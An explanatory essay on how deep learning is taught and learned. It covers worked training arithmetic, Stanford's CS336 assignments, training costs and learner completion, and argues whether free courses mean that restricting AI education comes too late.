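# Access to technical education in deep learning and its effect on who can build advanced AI

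## What it takes to train a neural network, and the argument about who can learn it

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which engineers fit large mathematical functions, called neural networks, to data instead of writing rules by hand. Chatbots, image generators and machine translation all use it. Universities, companies and individual engineers have put much of the field's mathematics, code and teaching material online for free. This raises two questions that are often confused: how many people could build the most advanced systems, and whether a government could still keep newcomers out of the field by restricting what they learn. The answers to both depend on what building a neural network involves.

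### Parameters, loss and gradient

The smallest part of a neural network is the unit, or artificial neuron. *The Matrix Calculus You Need For Deep Learning* (Parr and Howard, 2018) describes it as a short calculation that multiplies each input by a number called its weight, adds up the products and another number called the bias, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. The paper's example of such a function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. Without the non-linear function, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer.

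The weights and biases are the network's parameters. They start out as random numbers, and training adjusts them step by step to reduce the network's errors on data. This requires a loss, which is a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are, and a gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each parameter were increased slightly. Moving each parameter slightly in the direction opposite to its gradient entry lowers the loss. The engineer sets the size of the move by choosing a small multiplier called the learning rate.

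### One training step by hand

This example uses a network with one input, one hidden unit (a unit between input and output) and no biases. Its weights are w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 1.5. It is trained on a single example, in which the input x = 2 should produce the output y = 1. The loss is half the squared error, ½(y − 1)².

In the forward pass, the hidden unit computes 0.5 × 2 = 1, and ReLU leaves it at 1 because it is positive. The output is y = 1.5 × 1 = 1.5, so the loss is ½ × 0.5² = 0.125.

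The chain rule of calculus then gives the gradient, working from the loss back towards the input. The loss changes with the output at a rate of y − 1 = 0.5. The output is w2 times the hidden value, and the hidden value is 1, so the gradient for w2 is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Because w1 affects the output through the hidden unit, its gradient is 0.5 × 1.5 × 1 × 2 = 1.5, where the second factor is w2, the third is the slope of ReLU for positive numbers, and the fourth is the input.

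With a learning rate of 0.1, w1 becomes 0.5 − 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.35 and w2 becomes 1.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.45. For the same input, the hidden value is now 0.7, the output is 1.015 and the loss is about 0.0001, so one step has removed nearly all of the error.

That is largely due to the learning rate. The table below shows the same step from the same starting weights, with only the learning rate changed.

| Learning rate | New w1 | New w2 | New output | New loss |
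|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.485 | 1.495 | 1.450 | 0.101 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 1.45 | 1.015 | 0.0001 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 1.35 | 0.135 | 0.374 |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.5 |

At a learning rate of 0.3, the step overshoots and the network ends up worse than it began. At 0.4, the first weight turns negative, ReLU outputs zero, and both gradients become zero, so further steps on this example can't change the weights. The program would give no error message, so someone has to notice that the loss has stopped changing and know which setting to suspect.

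Real networks have billions of parameters, so nobody differentiates them by hand. Software libraries such as PyTorch record every operation in the forward pass and its local derivative, then multiply the derivatives together on the way back, a procedure called backpropagation. In *microgpt*, a guide from February 2026, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy wrote out the entire process for a small language model in 200 lines of plain Python, covering data, network, backpropagation, training and text generation. Karpathy writes that "everything else is just efficiency."

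### From one step to a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are usually words or fragments of words. In microgpt, which trains on about 32,000 first names, each letter is a token, and one extra marker for the start and end of a name brings the total to 27. The network takes in the tokens so far and gives a score to each possible next token. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results. The loss at each position is then the cross-entropy,

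loss = −log p(correct token),

averaged over the text. A probability of 1 for the correct token gives a loss of 0, and as the probability approaches 0 the loss grows without limit. Spreading probability evenly over 27 tokens gives −log(1/27), or about 3.3. In 1,000 training steps, which took about a minute on a laptop, Karpathy's model went from there to about 2.37. In terms of probability, the typical figure for the correct letter rose from under 4% to about 9%.

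The network in microgpt is a transformer, the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation. Its distinctive part is attention, through which the calculation at one position in the text draws on other positions. The network holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and multiplies it by three learned matrices to get three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score for how much the second matters to the first. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the result is the weighted average of the value vectors. If two positions have scores of 2 and 0, for instance, their weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. With all the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the formula is

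Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The division by √d has a statistical reason. If the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so long vectors produce large scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish, which would stall training. Dividing by √d brings the variance back to 1.

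A transformer runs several of these attention calculations in parallel, then applies a small two-layer network at each position, and repeats this pair of blocks many times. Each block adds its output to its input, which keeps gradients usable in deep networks. The survey *Machine Learning* (2025) still presents scaled dot-product attention and its parallel heads in the same form. Karpathy lists newer components in today's large models but judges that these models still alternate between attention and small networks.

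Pretraining means training a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting model continues documents rather than holding conversations, and according to a PyTorch guide, it is often bad at stopping. Developers fix this in post-training, which has two main parts. In supervised fine-tuning, they continue the same training on curated conversations instead of documents. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, which are scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Slides from UT Austin distinguish scores that imitate human preferences from scores that a program can verify, such as whether code passes its tests. The slides also cite a 2022 result in which human raters preferred the answers of a post-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a pretrained model with 175 billion, though only on one set of prompts.

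Training on verifiable scores became a major stage only in 2025, according to Karpathy (quoted in Willison, 2025). So someone who learned the field in 2022 would still recognise the network and the training step, but would not have learned about a stage that developers now rely on.

### The mathematics, and where universities teach it

The formulas above draw on three subjects. Layers and attention use linear algebra (vectors, dot products and matrix multiplication). The gradient uses calculus (partial derivatives and the chain rule). Cross-entropy and the √d correction use some probability (distributions, means and variances). Students of science, engineering or economics usually learn all of this in their first or second year at university. Parr and Howard assume only a first course in calculus, and they point out that linear algebra and multivariable calculus are usually taught as separate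 undergraduate courses, so learners have to connect them on their own. Stanford's 2025 language-model course, CS336, requires the same mathematics plus programming and some machine learning.

Parr and Howard go further, claiming that a person can become a "world-class" practitioner with very little calculus because software libraries compute the derivatives. They recommend learning to train networks first and studying the theory afterwards. They refer readers to Howard's own courses, so "world-class" should be read with some skepticism. The weaker claim, that one can train a working network without being able to derive its gradient, is hard to dispute. The mathematics becomes useful when a person has to read a research paper or work out why the fourth row of the table has a gradient of zero.

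### Counting the arithmetic

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. Its unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived a rule of thumb for transformers. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. The backward pass costs about twice as much, which adds four. Hence

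training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. By the same rule, training microgpt, which has 4,192 parameters, on at most 16,000 tokens takes no more than about 400 million FLOP.

The rule is an approximation that omits a part of attention whose computation grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues could neglect this part because their models' vectors were wide relative to the length of their texts. They also left out the parameters in the tables that turn tokens into vectors, whereas later work on the best balance between model size and data counted them. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines this difference. Even with these omissions, the rule still shows that training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the text takes about a hundred times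 the compute, while the formulas a student has to learn stay the same.

### Levels of competence

People can use AI without this knowledge. Someone can write prompts for a chatbot or connect a company's model to a spreadsheet without knowing what a gradient is. People who build networks vary enough in skill that describing them all as "trained" can mislead.

A practitioner can train, adapt and debug neural networks with existing methods. For example, a practitioner might retrain a public image classifier on a hospital's scans, see that the loss has stopped falling, and find out why. A research engineer can reproduce recent papers and run new experiments on large models. This requires more mathematics, as well as knowing how programs use memory and how to spread one calculation over many machines. A frontier team member works in an organisation that builds frontier models, which are at or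 near the highest general capability reached at the time, and contributes to training one.

*Building Machine Learning Systems from First Principles* (Reddi, 2026) addresses the step from practitioner to research engineer. Reddi complains that courses produce people who can train a model but cannot debug a memory failure. For example, Adam, a popular replacement for the plain update rule in the worked step, stores two running averages for every parameter, and a student can use it for years without knowing why it uses so much memory. Reddi calls such knowledge tacit, meaning that people have it but have not written it down, and argues that it comes from building the software's parts oneself. Yet Reddi's remedy is a free written curriculum that runs on a computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, so at least some of this knowledge can be written down. How well students learn from the curriculum is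 still untested.

Frontier work adds problems that are hard to practice at home. In the table above, a bad learning rate wastes a few seconds. Karpathy writes that at full scale, the right settings depend on the model's size, the amount of data in each step and the mix of that data, and a mistake can waste millions of dollars, so teams run smaller experiments before committing to a large run.

### Two senses of diffusion

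Writers on AI policy also use "diffusion" to mean two different things. One is the spread of AI use through firms and public services. A bank that licenses a model is part of this spread even if nobody there could train one. The other is the spread of the ability to build advanced models to more people, groups or countries. Teaching a million practitioners might greatly increase the use of AI while doing very little to spread the ability to build frontier models.

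*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) is about who can build advanced AI as chips and algorithms improve. These improvements lower the cost of reaching any given level of performance. For example, the cost of one standard image-recognition result fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects: more groups can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and each group can get better performance for the same budget (the performance effect). Because the groups with the largest budgets also benefit, they stay ahead and tend to reach new capabilities first, unless performance on the task has a ceiling.

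How cheaper training affects who can build advanced AI depends on what "advanced" means. If it means meeting a fixed standard, such as matching the best model of 2023, more groups should be able to build an advanced system each year. If it means reaching the frontier, cheaper training alone won't necessarily bring anyone closer.

### The central argument

The argument that links free education to the control of AI has three premises:

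1. The knowledge needed to build neural networks is public and free.
2. People with quantitative backgrounds can learn it in months.
3. Trained people are what limits who can build advanced systems.

Two conclusions follow, by different routes.

- **Conclusion A**, from all three premises: very many people could build advanced systems.
- **Conclusion B**, from premises 1 and 2 and the further claim that nobody can recall published knowledge: restricting teaching comes too late.

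In a June 2023 essay for his venture capital firm, a16z, Marc Andreessen defended something close to premise 1 and conclusion B. Unlike plutonium, he wrote, AI is "the easiest material in the world to come by – math and code". He cited thousands of free courses, books, papers and videos, and thought that only totalitarian measures could stop the spread. But he was arguing against a ban on AI as a whole, which is much broader than a ban on teaching. He mocked the idea of seizing GPUs, the chips on which developers train models, among other measures. Chips are physical goods, and the number of free courses doesn't affect whether a state can control them.

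Conclusion A is the more fragile of the two. It can fail through a shift in the meaning of "trained people". Months of study may well produce a practitioner, but if advanced systems require frontier team members, then premises 2 and 3 are about different people and the argument does not go through. It also fails if something other than people is in short supply. Suppose that every advanced system takes a team of 100 trained people and one very large allotment of compute. The number of systems the world can build at once is then the smaller of two quantities:

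trained people ÷ 100, and total compute ÷ compute per system.

Suppose there are a million trained people, enough to fill 10,000 teams, but only enough compute for ten systems. Ten systems get built, and training another million people doesn't change that. Premise 3 amounts to the claim that the supply of trained people, rather than compute, limits how many systems get built. Evidence about courses can't establish this, because courses affect only the supply of trained people. Pilz and colleagues do caution that large amounts of compute guarantee nothing without talented researchers, but this means only that skilled people are necessary, not that a shortage of them is the limit.

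Conclusion B still holds in the same imagined world. A million people already know the material, and copies of the textbooks and code are stored on computers in every country. A law against teaching the material would come too late, even though only ten groups could act on the knowledge. B can hold where A fails because it makes no assumption about what limits who can build advanced AI.

B does depend on premise 2. If competence took ten years of training under an expert, a government could cut off the supply of new experts by closing a few hundred laboratories, even if every textbook stayed in circulation. It has no comparable way to stop people from learning in a few months from downloaded files.

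B also applies only to what is already public. If a company has never released a technique, a rule against publishing it would not come too late. B does not count against compute restrictions either, which limit access to AI chips or the size of training runs. Someone can accept that it is too late to restrict courses and still think that governments can decide who trains the largest models.

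## Free courses, textbooks and training recipes, and who completes them

According to premise 1, the knowledge needed to build neural networks is public and free. For introductory material, this has been true since at least October 2011, when Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist, opened an online machine learning course to anyone. More than 100,000 people joined at the launch, and by 2022 enrolment had reached 4.5 million, according to a ranking of online courses on freeCodeCamp. The course took about 61 hours over 11 weeks. Students completed eight programming projects and learned to implement backpropagation. The lectures and assignments were free, but the certificate cost money.

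Some free university courses leave out the coursework as well as the certificate. Georgia Tech's machine learning course, in the same ranking, has free lectures, but only students enrolled for credit get the projects. People who only watch the lectures don't get practice at working out why a model's loss has stopped falling.

Free textbooks cover the same material in more depth. *Dive into Deep Learning* presents its examples as programs that readers can run and change, and Reddi reports that hundreds of universities use it. Howard's course series, fast.ai, starts with working applications and teaches the theory later. Karpathy's micrograd starts with the basics instead, using about 200 lines of Python to carry out backpropagation on single numbers, much like the worked step in the previous section. There is also free material on post-training. In *Lecture 5* of an online course, Lambert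 explains the rise of reasoning models, following two lectures on the theory and practice of reinforcement learning.

### CS336, assignment by assignment

These courses teach roughly what a practitioner needs, but a research engineer needs more, which makes premise 1 harder to defend for them. The most useful case is Stanford CS336, *Language Modeling from Scratch*, in which Percy Liang and Tatsunori Hashimoto have students build every part of a language model. The 2026 edition had 19 lectures between March 30 and June 3. The recordings are on YouTube, and the assignments and their automated tests are on GitHub.

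The lectures begin with tokenization and with counting memory and computation, then move on to network design, chips, and spreading training over many chips. Later lectures cover scaling laws, running a finished model, evaluation, data and post-training. Students should already know PyTorch well and understand how computers organise memory, as well as knowing the mathematics and machine learning described earlier. The staff warn students that they will write at least ten times as much code as in other AI classes.

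Assignment 1 starts with the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The handout, *CS336 Assignment 1 (basics)* (Stanford CS336, 2026), explains a method called byte-pair encoding. The program starts with 256 tokens, one for each possible value of a byte, the unit in which computers store text. It then repeatedly finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often and joins it into a new token. In the handout's example, a text contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "widest" three times and "newest" six times. The pairs "es" and "st" both occur nine times, and a tie-breaking rule selects "st". The next merge joins "e" to "st". After six merges, the program splits "newest" into "ne" and "west".

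Students then write the transformer, the loss and the optimizer (the rule that updates the parameters) without PyTorch's ready-made versions. They train a network of about 17 million parameters on 328 million tokens of simple children's stories. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, training takes about 3.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The staff expect it to run for 20 to 30 minutes on a B200, a recent Nvidia data-centre GPU.

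Most of the remaining work is experiments. Students raise the learning rate until training fails, reproducing the failure in the previous section's table at a more realistic scale. They remove or replace parts of the network one at a time and compare the losses. They retrain the same network on ordinary web pages and have to explain why its writing gets worse even though the computation stays the same. A small network can learn the narrow vocabulary and plots of children's stories, but the web is much more varied.

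Assignment 2 is about speed and memory. Students measure how long each part of their program takes and write a GPU kernel, which is a small program that runs on the chip itself. The kernel calculates attention block by block, so the GPU doesn't have to store the full table of scores. Students also rewrite the training program to run on several GPUs at once. Reddi finds this systems knowledge missing from most courses.

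Assignment 3 deals with the choice between a larger model and more text. With a fixed budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, the same rule of six allows a 100-million-parameter model about 17 billion tokens, but a 1.6-billion-parameter model only about 1 billion. A model that is too small can't fit the data, and one that is too large sees too little of it. The method in *CS336 Assignment 3 (scaling)* (Stanford CS336, 2025) is to train models of several sizes at each of several small budgets, note which size has the lowest loss at each budget, and fit a curve of the form

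best model size ∝ (compute)ᵃ.

If the exponent *a* were 0.5, then 10,000 times as much compute would call for a model 100 times as large, trained on 100 times as much text. Students may use up to 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP on experiments and must then predict the best model for five times as much compute.

In 2025, outsiders could do very little of this assignment. Students sent settings to a Stanford server and got back the final loss instead of training the models themselves, and the server responded only to requests from Stanford's network. Anyone could do the warm-up exercise, which used made-up data and was worth 5 of the 55 points. The staff rebuilt the assignment for 2026, but it may still be hard to run without a lot of computing power.

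In Assignment 4, students turn raw web pages into training text. According to *CS336 Assignment 4 (data)* (Stanford CS336, 2025), most researchers start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's free archive of over 250 billion pages. Students extract the text, identify its language, mask email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, and filter out pornography and abuse. Some quality rules are crude. For example, a page must have between 50 and 100,000 words, with an average word length of 3 to 10 letters. Students also train a classifier to distinguish pages from a trusted source, such as those Wikipedia links to, from random pages. At most stages they read about 20 examples and compare the program's decisions with their own judgement. Finally, they remove duplicates and train a model on the result.

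*CS336 Assignment 5 (alignment)* (Stanford CS336, 2025) covers post-training. In the 2025 edition, students start from Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose weights the Chinese company Alibaba had released, because the models they had built themselves were "far too weak" to reason about mathematics. The main method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes eight answers to each problem, and a program scores each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The group's average is then subtracted from each score. If two of the eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct answers get +0.75 and the others −0.25. The standard version also divides by the spread of the scores. Training then makes the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely.

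The students' own models were no use here because GRPO needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. If all eight answers to a problem are wrong, no score differs from the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

People outside Stanford have got this to work. *Training Math Reasoning Models with GRPO on Lambda Cloud with 2xH100s* (2026) describes a run on two rented H100s, Nvidia's previous generation of data-centre GPU, that raised the same Qwen model's accuracy from about 6% to about 25%. The Stanford staff set their students the same target of 25%. But they also cite research in which the model, before this training, did as well when given only the question as it did after more than 100 training steps with their elaborate instructions. So some of the gain in runs like these probably comes from the model getting used to an unfamiliar format. A student still learns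 to implement the method, but improves the model less than the percentages suggest.

### How current the material is, and who has copies

Stanford's free course CS336 has kept up with developments in the field. In the 2024 final assignment, students labelled example conversations and trained a model on human preferences. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and by late May CS336 students were implementing the method behind it. The 2026 edition added lectures on alternatives to standard attention and on models that handle images as well as text.

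The material has also spread beyond Stanford. Copies of the handouts are on personal websites. New York University adapted the reinforcement learning assignment, with permission, for *Building LLM Reasoners Assignment 3* (NYU, 2026). In *Stanford-CS336*, bhaochen published personal implementations of the course's assignments and warned that they may not be entirely accurate. Stanford could take its own course offline, but it could not withdraw all of this material, which supports the further claim behind conclusion B.

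In one small counterexample, a copyright claim took an already published dataset out of public circulation. Assignment 5 uses this dataset, a collection of competition mathematics problems called MATH, which Stanford's students could reach on the course's computers. The claim had little effect on teaching because the staff listed several free substitutes, though some were easier or less reliable.

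### What a training project involves that the course does not

CS336 follows the order of a real project closely enough that its gaps are easy to see. The table below combines the 2025 and 2026 editions.

| Stage of a project | What students do | What the course leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Filter a public archive of web pages | Licensing private text; paying experts to write examples |
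| Pretraining | Write every component and train small models, usually for under an hour | One run lasting weeks, on a model too expensive to train twice |
| Systems | Write a GPU kernel and code for several GPUs | Keeping thousands of chips working together |
| Scaling | Predict the best model for 10¹⁹ FLOP | Committing millions of dollars to such a prediction |
| Post-training | Improve another developer's model at mathematics | Turning one's own model into a general assistant |
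| Evaluation and release | Attend lectures on evaluation and on running models | Testing a model for dangerous abilities; serving millions of users |

Students learn each step of building a model, but no student takes a single model from raw web pages to useful reasoning. The last step, post-training, depends on a model that a company has pretrained for far more money than a class can spend. Assignment 5 includes optional work on safety.

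Some of the gaps are in scale. A student who can write code for several GPUs knows the principle of using thousands, though doing so brings new problems. The course staff warn that tricks that win the class competition on small models may fail in larger training runs. Other gaps are in methods that companies have never published, so no free course can teach them.

### Recipes that anyone can repeat

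A course teaches the parts of building a model separately, while a training recipe gives the code, data and settings behind a whole model in enough detail for others to repeat the work. The best example for someone studying alone is nanochat, which Karpathy released in late 2025. It covers every step from training the tokenizer to setting up a web page where the user can chat with the finished model. The code is about 15,000 lines of Python, according to an engineer's guide, *Nanochat*.

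*Writing an LLM from scratch, part 28* (2025) gives Karpathy's early prices. Training a model with 561 million parameters took about four hours on eight rented H100s and cost roughly $100, while one with 1.9 billion parameters cost about $800. The project then became a kind of race to match GPT-2, OpenAI's best language model of 2019, as cheaply as possible. Documentation for the project hosted by Mintlify lists the exact command for a run on January 29, 2026 that took 3.04 hours and 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1,300 times the computation of the children's-story model in CS336. The run costs about $72 at $24 an hour for the eight chips, or about $20, according to Mintlify, on cheaper machines that the owner can take back at any time.

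| Model | Time | Cost | Score on a common set of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | 168 hours | about $43,000 | 0.2565 |
| nanochat, January 2026 | 3.04 hours | about $72 | 0.2585 |
| nanochat, later in 2026 | 1.65 hours | about $48 | 0.2626 |

The figures for GPT-2 and the latest run, both from *Nanochat*, imply that the cost fell by a factor of about 900 in seven years. This is the access effect that Pilz and colleagues described, but the fixed standard here is a 2019 model, which is very weak compared with today's. Nanochat's maintainers accept only improvements that work across several model sizes, so the recipe is more than a set of tricks for one small model, but this is far from showing that it would work at a thousand times the size.

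Some people train models on their own hardware instead of renting it. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 28* describes training a 163-million-parameter model on an RTX 3090, a graphics card for gaming PCs. With recipes like these, a person can see every stage of making a small language model for less than the price of a laptop.

### The cost of studying alone

The material is free to study, but practising it requires a computer that can train networks. A sponsor gives Stanford's students GPU time. For everyone else, the CS336 website lists rental prices. In March 2026, a single B200 GPU rented for between $4.99 and $6.69 an hour at the standard rate.

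Based on the handouts, the experiments in Assignment 1 take a total of 17 hours on a B200, including 10 for the class competition, and cost between $85 and $114. Excluding its competition, the 2025 version of Assignment 5 takes another 36 hours on an H100, or $72 to $118 at the prices Stanford listed in June 2025. Together, the two assignments cost about $157 to $232.

Marcel Rød, who helps teach the course, gave a similar figure in *CS336* (kristianpaul, 2026), a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News. Rød estimated that a learner who rents GPUs without being very careful will spend around $200, and that scaling down many of the problems brings this below $50. One rental company also gives away $30 of computing time each month. At its price of $6.25 an hour, two months' allowance covers the seven hours needed for Assignment 1, excluding the competition.

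Much of the first assignment runs on a good laptop. On an Apple M4 Max with 36 gigabytes of memory, the staff trained their model on about an eighth of the usual text in 36 minutes with the graphics processor, or 82 minutes without it. The resulting stories were noticeably worse, including one in which a character struggles "to find a way to dance shining".

Learners in the same discussion thought Rød was overlooking how hard it can be to get the hardware working. One of them, fg137, who had finished most of the 2025 course, wrote that beginners spend hours getting a rented GPU to work, for instance because the software expects a particular version of Nvidia's tools. On a Mac, a mistake with memory could freeze the machine. Experienced engineers would solve such problems quickly, but they have less need of the course. And $200, a modest sum for a software engineer in a rich country, is a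 lot for many students elsewhere.

Reddi's curriculum, TinyTorch, is meant to remove the hardware barrier entirely. Its 20 modules need no GPU. Students build a small version of PyTorch in plain Python, starting with arrays of numbers, layers and automatic differentiation. By the eighth module they can train a network with their own code. They then build image networks or language models and learn to make them smaller and faster. Along the way, they test their code by using it to recreate famous systems, from the 1958 perceptron to the transformer.

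Students also measure memory from the first module onwards. A model with 1.5 billion parameters takes up 6 gigabytes at 4 bytes per parameter. Training needs another 6 gigabytes for the gradients and 12 for the two running averages that the Adam optimizer keeps. The total is 24 gigabytes, which is all the memory of an RTX 3090, before the card has stored any results from the forward pass. Students can learn to do this calculation without a GPU, and can then avoid wasting money on renting the wrong one.

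TinyTorch makes the ideas behind CS336's second assignment available to people who have only an old computer, but they would still need to borrow or rent a GPU to practise them. Reddi designed TinyTorch for a single machine and refers people who urgently need GPU or multi-machine skills to other tutorials. Students also need to know some Python and the basics of neural networks before they start.

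### Who finishes

Enrolment figures include people who signed up but never watched a lecture. By 2022, about 166,000 people had rated Ng's course, or roughly one for every 27 of the 4.5 million enrolled. People can rate a course they abandoned or finish one without rating it, so this ratio isn't a completion rate, but it suggests that enrolment is a poor estimate of how many people learned the material.

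CS336 has no enrolment figure for outsiders, because they can watch the videos and copy the assignments without registering. The evidence on who completes it consists of individual reports. In the Hacker News discussion, sonabinu described organising a group to follow the course online, one lecture a week. The group began with more than 30 people and ended with 8, about a quarter, even though its members had volunteered for a difficult course and had company. Those who stayed to the end may not have completed all five assignments.

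Even those who do well tend to take much longer than Stanford's ten weeks. One learner, fg137, had a decent foundation in deep learning and skipped some of the most expensive tasks, but still took several months of evenings and weekends. Another spent a year on the first two assignments. People who gave up early have little reason to join a discussion like this, so learners' overall results are probably worse than these accounts suggest.

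Prior education is one reason. Before starting CS336, a learner needs a course in machine learning, and before that some calculus, linear algebra and programming. There are free courses in all of these too. One commenter found enough preparation in the 2024 edition of Stanford's CS224N, an earlier course on language processing, and 13 chapters of a free online textbook. But each extra course is another chance to drop out. Language adds to the difficulty, since the handout for Assignment 1 is 47 pages of technical English.

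People studying at home also get less help. In 2026, Stanford's students had eight office-hour sessions a week with five members of staff, and could ask questions in a shared chat. Someone at home has the automatic tests, which show that an answer is wrong but often not why, and can report errors in the assignments on GitHub. Videos can reach any number of people at almost no extra cost, but teaching staff can help only a limited number, and Rød mentioned that the course had to turn away even some of Stanford's own students.

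Premise 1 is about whether the knowledge is available, so none of this makes it false. The knowledge a practitioner needs is available, as is most of what a research engineer needs, apart from some exercises that depend on Stanford's computers and whatever companies keep to themselves. Low completion rates bear on the step from free knowledge to "very many people" in conclusion A, but the number of people who finish matters more there than the rate. If only 1 in 100 of the people who enrolled in Ng's course finished it, that would still be 45,000 people. However, the course was designed in 2011, six years before the transformer, and they would need several more courses before they could attempt CS336.

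## How long it takes a person with a quantitative background to become competent

Premise 2 is that people with quantitative backgrounds who keep studying need only months to become competent, so it could be true even though many people drop out of free courses. Whether it is true depends on when we start counting and what the person must be able to do by the end. An engineer who can retrain an image classifier and a physicist who works on a frontier model may both say that they have learned machine learning. The evidence on how long it takes to reach either level is mostly personal accounts and training programmes' reports on their own results.

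### Three engineers who retrained

Greg Brockman is unusually open about his failures in *How I became a machine learning practitioner*. He had been an engineer at the payments company Stripe before he co-founded OpenAI. For OpenAI's first three years, he wanted to learn machine learning but made little progress, partly because the company always needed his software skills. In July 2017 he tried to train a network to imitate human players of the video game Dota 2. He lost track of which code had produced which result, and small bugs kept corrupting his experiments. A colleague started from his work, then found a way to get better results without it.

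In November 2018 Brockman set aside three months to build a chatbot. He studied the language modules of OpenAI's curriculum for its own trainees, built two kinds of language model and read papers line by line. He learned most from trying to speed up GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model, which required changes throughout the code. He threw away several attempts, but within days he had a faster version working and understood how the whole model fitted together. He then started a real project, advised by Ilya Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, two senior researchers at OpenAI. After nine months in all, he was starting to feel competent, though he still wanted more practice at basic tasks such as choosing how the learning rate should change during training.

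Brockman's first three months are good evidence that a strong programmer can become a practitioner in that time. The other six took him towards research engineering, but few people have a salary from OpenAI and advisers like his. The total rises from nine months to about two years if we count from the failed Dota project. He blames the delay on his reluctance to be a beginner again, rather than on the difficulty of the material. He may be right, but plenty of other experienced engineers will have the same reluctance, and an estimate that leaves it out will be too low for them.

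Tom Brown gives a shorter time in *How I made the switch to AI research*. Brown had graduated from MIT and built web startups for eight years. In 2015 he joined South Park Commons, a community for people changing careers, and blocked off three months to teach himself machine learning. He and other members took a series of courses and met to discuss papers. After six months of focused work he had a job at OpenAI, and he presumably lived on savings until then.

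Brown's six months ended with a job offer, which doesn't measure how skilled he had become. IANS (2026), an Indian news agency, reported in September that Brown recalled starting to study AI in 2014, knowing some of the people at OpenAI, and joining as one of its first 20 employees "to do engineering work". So he may have studied some AI before the six months began, and OpenAI hired him at least partly for skills he already had. By the time he helped found Anthropic, he had spent years working alongside OpenAI's researchers.

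A third engineer, Daniel Ziegler, was strong at software engineering but knew only the basics of machine learning, according to *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018) by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He asked Dario Amodei, who then led OpenAI's safety team, what to study, and spent about six full-time weeks on reinforcement learning with a housemate. They read 20 to 30 papers, at roughly two hours each including discussion, and programmed several of the main algorithms themselves, spending two to ten days on each. They debugged one until it performed nearly as well as OpenAI's own version. OpenAI then hired Ziegler as a machine learning engineer. In hindsight, he wished he had spent a little longer on the mathematics.

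Research engineers reproduce published algorithms as part of their work, so Ziegler went somewhat beyond the practitioner level, though only in one branch of the field and with 2018 models. According to the same guide, learning to write and debug such algorithms takes at least 200 hours after the basics.

Brockman once gave a much lower figure than any of these. In a Y Combinator interview about the Dota project, Sam Altman asked how soon a solid engineer with no AI experience could be productive at OpenAI, and Brockman answered "from day one". He was thinking of work such as running computer clusters and building tools around the network. Szymon Sidor, a researcher on the project, said that most of the project was engineering and that the machine learning science might have taken a few person-weeks. Brockman himself did this kind of work productively for three years without becoming a machine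 learning practitioner, so a job at an AI company is weak evidence that someone can train a network.

### ARENA's two cohorts of 2026

ARENA runs a full-time programme in London for people who want to do technical work on AI safety. An optional first week covers the basics of neural networks. The next three weeks cover transformers and interpretability (finding out what a network computes internally), reinforcement learning, and language model evaluation. Participants spend the fifth week on their own projects. They program in pairs, with help from teaching assistants.

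Participants rated their own skills from 1 to 10 before and after the programme. The table compares the winter cohort, ARENA 7.0, with the summer cohort, which ARENA covered in a separate report.

| | ARENA 7.0, January–February | ARENA 8.0, May–June |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | about 370 | 571 |
| Participants who finished | 29 | 26 |
| Had or were pursuing a doctorate | 7 | 12 |
| Had at least a year as a software engineer | 7 | 4 |
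| Neural network basics, before and after | 6.2 → 8.7 | 5.7 → 8.0 |
| PyTorch | 4.9 → 7.4 | 4.3 → 7.0 |
| Interpretability | 3.7 → 7.0 | 3.7 → 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.0 → 7.0 | 3.0 → 6.0 |
| Evaluation of language models | 4.5 → 7.9 | 3.7 → 7.3 |
| Participants' estimate of time to learn it alone | 9.4 weeks | 9.6 weeks |

The starting scores show that these people were not beginners, and ARENA says it isn't an entry-level programme. They already had some knowledge of neural networks and added to it over five weeks.

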